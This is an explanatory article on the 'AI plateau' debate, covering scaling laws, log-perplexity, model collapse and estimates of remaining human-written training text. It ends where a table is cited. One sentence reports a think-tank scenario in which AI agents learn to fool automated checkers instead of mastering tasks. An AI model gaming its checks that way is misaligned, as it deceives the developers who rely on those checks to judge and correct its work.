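# The "AI plateau" and "model collapse" arguments against continued scaling, and how capability trends have tested them

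## What do people claim when they say AI will plateau?

An AI plateau is a predicted period in which artificial intelligence systems stop improving, or improve so slowly that further spending on them makes little difference. The prediction mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For years developers have improved these models by making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power, a strategy called scaling. Critics give three reasons to expect scaling to fail. Developers could run out of human-written text. Models that learn from machine-written text could degrade, an effect called model collapse. And the gains from larger training runs could shrink until nobody wants to fund those runs.

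The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued early for a plateau in his March 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" (deep learning is the technique behind language models), and he defended the claim again in Fortune (2025). Few people in the industry agreed at the time. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people talked of scaling all the way to superintelligence, and the milder belief that larger models would keep getting better lasted until late 2024, according to Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor in *Is AI progress slowing down?* Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Policy analysts now treat a plateau as one future to plan for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, includes a scenario for 2030 in which progress stalls. It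 compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off at about 500 knots.

### How developers build a language model

Language models train on text, which developers collect, clean and split into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI used a vocabulary of 201,088 possible tokens for its gpt-oss models and trained them on trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

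In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the process. The model starts with random weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. It receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, based on the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. This loop runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has learned many facts and patterns and can continue almost any text. It makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions.

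Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward the kinds of answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They also let it attempt tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a math problem or a program with tests, and reward the correct attempts (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The machine learning educator Sebastian Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a job.

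Developers can also vary inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. A model can reply immediately, or it can first write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning, splitting a problem into steps and comparing possible answers. More inference compute can therefore let a model solve harder problems without any change to its weights.

For most of the past decade, the dependable way to get a better model was a larger pretraining run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, reported that loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) grew. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. It let a company train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how good a huge one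 would be before paying to train it. Model size, data and compute have to grow together, because a large model trained on too little text starts to memorize it, and a small model can't absorb everything in a very large dataset.

So developers have increased training compute for the largest models about fivefold a year and the size of training sets about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a training set becomes almost a hundred times larger in five years. The report puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at roughly $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. The supply of human writing and most budgets grow more slowly than this.

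### Log-perplexity on one sentence

Much of the plateau debate concerns pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to the correct next token in text it has not seen before. Lower is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word counts as one token, a few invented probabilities are enough to work through the calculation.

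| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The three penalties add up to 8.52, and dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of 2.84. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 17, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. If a better model doubled all three probabilities, its log-perplexity would drop by 0.69, to 2.15. Guessing uniformly at random from the 201,088 tokens of the gpt-oss vocabulary would score 12.2. A real measurement uses the same calculation on a much longer text.

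Greene points out that with logarithms to base 2, the sum is also the smallest number of bits that could store the text for a reader who has the same model. Here that is 12.3 bits for three words. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

Comparing log-perplexity across companies can be misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, warned in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and different data sets give different scores. In the earlier example, suppose another tokenizer cuts "chocolate" into two pieces, and the model gives the whole word the same probability as before. The total penalty is still 8.52, but it is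 now spread over four tokens instead of three, so the log-perplexity improves by a quarter, to 2.13, although the model has learned nothing.

### The three arguments

The argument from a shortage of text goes like this:

1. The pretraining loss keeps falling only if developers add fresh text as they add compute.
2. The stock of public human text is finite, and developers' demand for it grows faster than people write.
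3. Nothing else can do the work of fresh human text.
4. So the loss will stop falling once developers have used the stock.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gave this argument its standard form and forecast when training sets would grow as large as the whole stock of data. People dispute the size of the stock, but the argument depends mainly on premise 3, which Villalobos and colleagues did not endorse. They named three possible ways to keep making progress: synthetic data (text that models write or rewrite for training), learning from other fields where data are plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token.

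The collapse argument attacks synthetic data, the first of those exits:

1. New models train partly on text that earlier models wrote, either because developers chose it or because the web is full of it.
2. A model's output overrepresents what is common in its training data and underrepresents what is rare.
3. Each generation inherits the gaps of the one before, and nothing puts the missing material back.
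4. So models get worse from one generation to the next.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought this claim to wide attention. The claim depends on the second half of premise 3. A developer who keeps the old human text in the mix, or who runs machine-written programs and discards the ones that fail, restores some of what would otherwise be lost. Whether that is enough has to be tested by experiment. It would not be enough under the stronger version of the claim in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which describes collapse as a process that even a very small share of synthetic text can set off and that larger scale does not cure.

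The argument from flattening returns needs no shortage of anything in particular:

1. Each equal improvement requires developers to multiply their resources, where adding a fixed amount would once have seemed enough.
2. Money, chips and electricity cannot go on multiplying.
3. Developers have no cheaper source of improvement.
4. So progress slows to a crawl.

A writer on the economics site Econlib illustrates the argument with a person who has read and understood ten well-chosen economics books. That reader would still learn from more books, but less from each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies may sharply cut their investment if sales do not justify it, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in compute. Premise 3 again needs the most scrutiny, because a better algorithm or post-training method would provide the cheaper source of improvement that it rules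 out. Marcus makes a different objection in Fortune. He quotes his 2022 complaint that the measures which had improved with scale were the wrong ones, and that complaint would apply even if scaling were free.

People often combine the arguments into a chain in which text runs out, developers turn to synthetic data, models collapse, and extra compute stops helping because no good training data is left. That conclusion depends on every step holding. In a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, a "data wall" limits progress, and training on automatically checked tasks doesn't get around it because AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) learn to fool the checkers instead of mastering the tasks. The arguments can also stand separately. Machine-written text could spoil the web while plenty of human text remained, and returns could flatten even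 with an endless supply of both.

### Three meanings of "plateau"

People who say AI will plateau may mean that the pretraining loss will stop falling, that each further gain will cost more, or that finished systems will stop gaining abilities. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

A plateau can mean that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, stops falling. Abilities can still rise when the loss is flat. For example, a company could keep one base model for two years and, in that time, find a cheap post-training method that doubles the number of programming jobs the finished system can do. The loss would not change, because it does not take reinforcement learning into account, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Good evidence for a plateau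 in the loss would be a series of base models, each trained with clearly more compute and data, that predict the same unseen text no better than the last. A continued fall in the loss on that text would be evidence against a plateau. A flat stretch in which nobody trained a much larger model is weak evidence, because the loss might have fallen if someone had.

Rising cost is a separate issue, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple way to think about it. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting through *t* steps is *pᵗ*, so the longest task it completes with success rate *s* is *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. The table sets *s* at 50% and adds invented prices.

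| Cost of training | Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 90% | | about 7 steps |
| $100 million | 95% | 5 points | about 14 steps |
| $1 billion | 97.5% | 2.5 points | about 27 steps |
| $10 billion | 98.75% | 1.25 points | about 55 steps |

Each row costs ten times as much as the one above and improves accuracy by half as much as the previous step did. The third column alone suggests that progress is slowing, but the length of task the system can complete doubles with each row. If the loss also falls from row to row, progress has "plateaued" only in the sense that each gain costs more. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, since real systems' accuracy can change during a task and they sometimes catch their own mistakes.

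Tracking the money or compute needed for each equal step of improvement would test the cost claim. A rising amount supports the claim, and a steady or falling amount, perhaps due to better algorithms, counts against it. But scaling laws already imply that the amount will rise. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern therefore argues, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, that "diminishing returns" should mean returns worse than the known laws predict. By that definition, an improvement that matches the laws' predictions doesn't show diminishing returns, even if it is expensive.

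Finally, abilities could stall even while other measures kept improving. Training could get cheaper every year and the loss could keep dropping, but if all of the improvement went into predicting boilerplate, such as the license notices at the top of code files, customers would notice no difference. Evidence for this kind of plateau would be a set of hard tasks that new systems keep failing, as their predecessors did, even with ample inference compute. A system that completes tasks no earlier one could do is evidence against it. Tests on which systems already score close to 100% can't provide evidence either way, because their scores have to flatten whether or not the systems keep improving.

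People who say AI will stop getting better usually mean that its abilities will stop improving. The shortage and collapse arguments are mainly about what pretraining can deliver, so they support this claim only if finished systems cannot improve for long unless their base models do. Pachocki lends that premise some support when he writes that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of pretraining. If so, a pretraining loss that stopped falling would eventually hold back everything built on the base model. Don't Worry About the Vase puts more weight on the later stages, arguing that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, post-training also varies so much that two teams with the same budget can end up with models of very different ability.

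## What do scaling laws say about diminishing returns?

Scaling laws support the first premise of the argument from flattening returns, that developers must multiply their resources for each equal cut in pretraining loss. The harder questions are how fast the gains shrink and whether a small reduction in loss means only a small improvement in what a system can do.

### Two sets of experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models and compared their losses. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss depended strongly on model size, the amount of data and training compute, but little on whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

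The loss followed a power law in each of these three resources, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the resource by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, wherever you start.

| Resource | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss | Increase that would halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.84 | about 9,000-fold |
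| Tokens | 0.095 | × 0.80 | about 1,500-fold |
| Training compute | 0.050 | × 0.89 | about 1,000,000-fold |

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. That 5% cut requires a million extra parameters if the model has a million, and a billion extra if it has a billion. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in their discussion that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale."

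"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways: from the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, from groups of different-sized models trained with the same compute, and from a formula fitted to all the runs. All three methods suggested that model size and data should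 grow at about the same rate. Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it over the course of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the data. This model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Much of the poor return from growing models on a fixed 300 billion tokens came from how developers had divided compute between model size and data, though an observer might have blamed scaling itself.

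### The loss formula, with numbers

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ*

- *L* is the pretraining loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain which word comes after "I really like".
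- *A*/*Nᵅ* is the penalty for having a model of limited size. *A* sets how large the penalty is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B*/*Dᵝ* is the penalty for training on a limited amount of data, with *B* and β playing the same roles.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, *N* is 70 billion and *D* is 1.4 trillion. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,868 = 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,517 = 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937.

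The table repeats the calculation for larger runs. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a run with ten times the parameters and ten times the data uses a hundred times the compute. The last column uses a later estimate of the constants.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
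| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10× | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.123, and the next lowers it by only 0.061. Both gains fit the same trend, in which each hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss that training can remove (the sum of the two penalties), from 0.247 to 0.124 and then to 0.062. The second gain is smaller because there was less removable loss left to halve.

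The formula also quantifies the need to increase model size and data together. A 70-billion-parameter model could not get below a loss of 1.773 even with unlimited data, and a model of unlimited size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below 1.853. This is the mathematical basis for the data shortage argument, although the formula assumes fresh text, and repeated text follows its own scaling laws.

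*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 2024 constants. Without the original data, the team reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. Their best fit was *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They also found two faults in the original estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as they later confirmed. The new constants imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the old ones. This agrees with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

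The correction doesn't change the shape of the curve, but it changes how much room for improvement seems to remain. The two estimates of *E* differ by about 0.13, roughly as much as the gain from the first hundredfold increase in compute. Researchers infer *E* by extending a curve far past their data, and its value also depends on the tokenizer and the text, so it is a shaky basis for saying that models are close to the limit.

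### What would count as a break

A small improvement is therefore no evidence that scaling has failed. Suppose the original constants describe a developer's models correctly, and the developer trains the 700-billion-parameter model in the table. A measured loss of 1.815 would match the law's prediction, even though it is only 0.044 better than the row above. A loss of 1.85 would be worse than predicted, but one bad run could result from a bug or worse data, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed alone moves the loss by about 0.02. The result would suggest a real departure from the law if careful reruns confirmed it and still larger models missed their predictions by growing amounts.

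A developer also has to make the prediction from its own smaller runs. At 700 billion parameters, predictions from the two sets of constants in the table already differ by 0.07. The form of the equation is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a newer one in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. Both fit existing runs closely. In one test of extrapolation far beyond the fitted runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large (9.82 against 1.57), while in another the two errors were nearly equal. Some apparent breaks in the scaling trend will therefore be due to faults in the equation.

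Charts that plot loss against compute or time can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train a small model far past that point because small models take less compute to run. As the formula predicts, such a model has a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved. Plotting loss against time is even less informative. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Testing a scaling law against either rate would require the size and training data of each model.

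Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail eventually. Beyond about 10²⁴ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, their compute law predicted lower losses than their data law allowed. But this contradiction arose from their advice to add data slowly as compute grows. If data grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the data law implies a compute exponent of 0.5 × 0.095, or about 0.048. That almost matches the compute law's 0.050, so most of the contradiction disappears.

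### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that a scaling law can hold perfectly and still describe poor returns on compute. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. In the original chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow faster than the third or fourth power. Ord told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that halving the loss again would take another factor of a million, and that the halving after that was "probably" out of reach.

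Ord is right that reducing loss takes a lot of compute, but his figure of a million overstates the difficulty because it treats the irreducible loss, *E*, as something a better model could remove. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.937, since 0.97 is far below *E*. The removable part halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small decrease in it could represent a large improvement in quality. Ord also notes that Chinchilla's loss bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling, but a curve approaching a floor would bend the same way.

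His treatment of better algorithms is also open to question. He cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, but objects that this reduces the compute needed at every point on the curve without making the curve less steep. That is true, but five years at that rate gives a factor of 243, enough to halve the removable loss more than once. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a similar problem with forecasts that assume methods stay the same. Extrapolation on a programming test suggested that a $1 billion model would pass about 80% of problems and a $1 trillion model only 90%. People had already beaten those scores by using existing models more inventively.

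Ord argues that buying more chips can stop being a good way to get useful abilities even if the pretraining scaling laws continue to hold. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he says he is neutral on whether they will. He does not conclude that AI must stall, and he accepts that progress over time has been impressive and that practical benefits may grow much faster than accuracy.

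### Small gains and long tasks

The best-developed reply to Ord concerns tasks with many steps. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a system with accuracy *p* per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that length tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

The longer task length comes from a tenfold drop in the error rate, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. At high accuracies, the feasible length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so making tasks ten times longer always requires ten times fewer errors. The formula doesn't show how much compute that takes. If, for illustration, errors per step fell in proportion to the removable loss, a hundredfold increase in compute would halve the errors and double the task length. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would take almost three years.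 Yet Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organization, in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every seven months. Either errors fall faster than the loss does, or much of the improvement comes from something other than larger pretraining runs.

The formula also assumes that accuracy is constant and that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant and errors independent, that result would imply an accuracy of at most about 95.5% per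 step, well below the model's accuracy at the start.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Even when the record had no mistakes, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Planting more mistakes in the record reduced it further. Very large models handled the length well but still made more errors after seeing errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test with all the words in one turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% success and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.990% and 99.948% per step, a difference that an ordinary short test would miss.

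Independence can also fail in the other direction. Ord had modeled AI agents as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, but he now points to an analysis by Gus Hamilton that shows the chance decreasing as the task goes on. One possible reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. If a system has 99.9% accuracy per step on half its tasks and 90% on the rest, its average is about 95%, and the formula predicts that it will complete 13 steps half the time. It would actually complete about 32 steps half the time, because the tasks it hasn't failed after the early steps are mostly the easy ones. So the formula gives good reason to distrust short tests, but it doesn't reliably predict how long a task a particular system can handle. Adding numbers from a dictionary is also far simpler than real work, where a system has to choose its own steps.

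Task length alone also doesn't show whether the compute was worth buying. In the discussion with Ord, the commenter Ben West noted that if people earn a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so the added value cannot pay for more than twice the compute. West thought this too simple and cited OpenAI's argument that stronger models bring in the revenue to fund more compute. OpenAI's charts showed revenue and compute both tripling each year. Ord suspected that it was mostly revenue that determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

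### Why the loss does not reveal which abilities appear

None of these formulas gives the loss at which a model will be able to debug a program or prove a theorem. Most of the tokens in the average have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and a new model raises its probability of getting that token right from 1% to 99%. The loss on that token falls by ln(99), or about 4.6, so the average loss falls by 0.0046. The model can now do the calculation reliably, but the change in average loss is smaller than the effect of a different random seed. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount.

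Lower loss doesn't always raise test scores, because scores often depend on the probabilities of wrong answers too. If a model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20%, its loss on that answer falls. But if one wrong option rises from 5% to 25% at the same time, the model picks a wrong answer.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how unevenly lower loss can translate into better task performance. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's log-perplexity was only about 0.08 lower than Gopher's, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of the test text. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

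The formula also has no term for anything that happens after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026) estimated how quickly publicly downloadable reasoning models had improved when their base models' perplexity was held constant. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models overall.

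## How much human text is there, and has it run out?

The data penalty in Chinchilla's loss formula keeps shrinking only while developers find new training text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has published the standard estimates of when that text will run out. In 2022 its researchers expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In 2024 they changed the estimate to between 2026 and 2032. The first predicted date has passed and developers have kept finding text, although site owners have blocked them from part of the web.

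### The 2022 forecast

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the growth of the stock of data. It projected the size of training sets first by continuing the historical trend, and then by using Chinchilla's rule to calculate how much data developers would need for the compute they would probably have. The table gives the dates when the data would run out under each projection, in decimal years with 90% intervals.

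| Stock | Used up, if the historical trend continues | Used up, projecting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

High-quality text totaled about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from web pages and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The low-quality row covers the much larger amount of ordinary online writing.

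Villalobos and colleagues called their own assumptions unrealistic. Their dates hold only if trends in the use and production of data continue and nobody finds a much better way to learn from limited data. They expected high-quality text to run out within about three years, but when they polled some of Epoch AI's staff, the average estimate was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

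### How the 2024 revision counts the supply

In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues built up the stock by multiplication:

1. They took Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and estimated that it holds 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. They measured the plain text on an average page in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. It came to about 7,000 bytes.
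3. They divided by 4 bytes per token.
4. They kept only the 10% to 40% of the text that developers could use without hurting the model. This range came from experiments in which filtered web text trained better models than unfiltered text.
5. They multiplied by a factor of up to 5, because a model can usefully read the same text more than once.

The first three steps give 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues drew each number from a range rather than using a single value, and their median was 510 trillion. Keeping a fifth of that leaves about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. Counting each token four times gives about 400 trillion. Epoch AI describes the result, the effective stock, as "on the order of 300 trillion tokens", with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

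The 300 trillion figure counts repeated readings of the same text, so it should be compared only with the total number of tokens a model reads in training. A training set that the model reads once should be compared with the 100 trillion tokens of different text.

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much people write. They put the text uploaded in 2024 at 180 to 500 trillion tokens and the accumulated total at 3,100 trillion. That total includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is an upper bound on public text. The public stock grows slowly. New pages appear, but 2% to 16% of links stop working each year, and the size of Google's index seems to have changed little in a decade. The forecast allows for growth of 0% to 10% a year.

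Two findings account for most of the difference from 2022. Carefully filtered web pages train better models than curated collections do, which raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text more than once, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, these findings raise the 2022 estimate from 10 trillion to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion.

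### From a stock to a date

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. If *S* is the stock, *D* the current size of a training set and *g* its yearly growth factor, the time left in years is

*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(*g*)

With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, this gives ln(30) / ln(2.4) = 3.40 / 0.875 = 3.9 years from 2024. If the stock grows by 5% a year, this rises to 4.1 years. The next table varies the stock and the growth rate of training datasets. Epoch AI more recently measured dataset growth of 3.7-fold a year. The 1.5-fold column is a hypothetical slow case.

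| Effective stock | Years left from 2024 at 1.5× a year | At 2.4× | At 3.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 300 trillion | 8.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 trillion | 11.4 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

At 2.4-fold annual growth, a stock ten times larger delays the date when text runs out by only 2.6 years. The growth rate therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the size of the stock, and it is less stable.

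Villalobos and colleagues did not expect the growth to last, because it depended on fast growth in compute. They averaged the historical trend with a second projection, *D* = √(20*C*/6), where *D* is the number of training tokens and *C* is the compute used in the largest training run. The formula assumes 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028, would use 408 trillion tokens, or about the whole effective stock. Their median date for using up the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

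The stock would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text. With five times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends, a run with the same compute needs √5, or about 2.2, times the data, and the stock lasts until 2027. With a hundred times as many, the run needs ten times the data, and the stock would have run out in 2025.

### "Peak data" and the closing of the web

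Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, gave the shortage argument its slogan in December 2024, when he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He called data the fossil fuel of AI. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, so pretraining as the field knew it would end. He suggested agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was less worried in 2023, when he put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%, according to Villalobos and colleagues.

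Sutskever was right that the supply barely grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses growth rates of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. But training sets had not peaked when he spoke. Four months later, Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5. Models had written some of that text, so the doubling overstates the growth in human-written training text.

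Developers also can't use all the text that exists. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind common training sets. Within a year, site owners had used robots.txt to fully restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and over 28% of the tokens from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service that forbid crawling covered 45% of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

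If companies obeyed all the terms of service and C4 is typical of the web, the growth formula implies that losing 45% of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by ln(1/0.55) / ln(2.4) years, or about eight months. The loss of quality could be worse than the loss of volume, since news sites and other professional publishers restrict crawlers more than abandoned blogs do. However, compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and new restrictions do not delete copies that companies have already made.

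Lawsuits and licensing have put a price on some of the text. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, while other publishers sold access. Reddit, for example, reportedly agreed to let Google train on its posts for about $60 million a year. If developers needed clear permission for all the text they use, they would have much less of it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), the largest open collection of text that is either out of copyright or permissively licensed, holds about 2 trillion tokens.

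### What developers have disclosed

The most useful recent count comes from Microsoft AI (2026), which trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human data. The company used no synthetic data in pretraining and tried to remove machine-written text from what it collected. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion, so training probably covered the corpus about once.

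Other totals contain a lot of synthetic text. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* reports more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens out of 17 trillion, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion out of 22 trillion. The table adds figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026). The rows for Llama 4, Qwen3 and GLM 4.5 come from Epoch AI's list of training sets.

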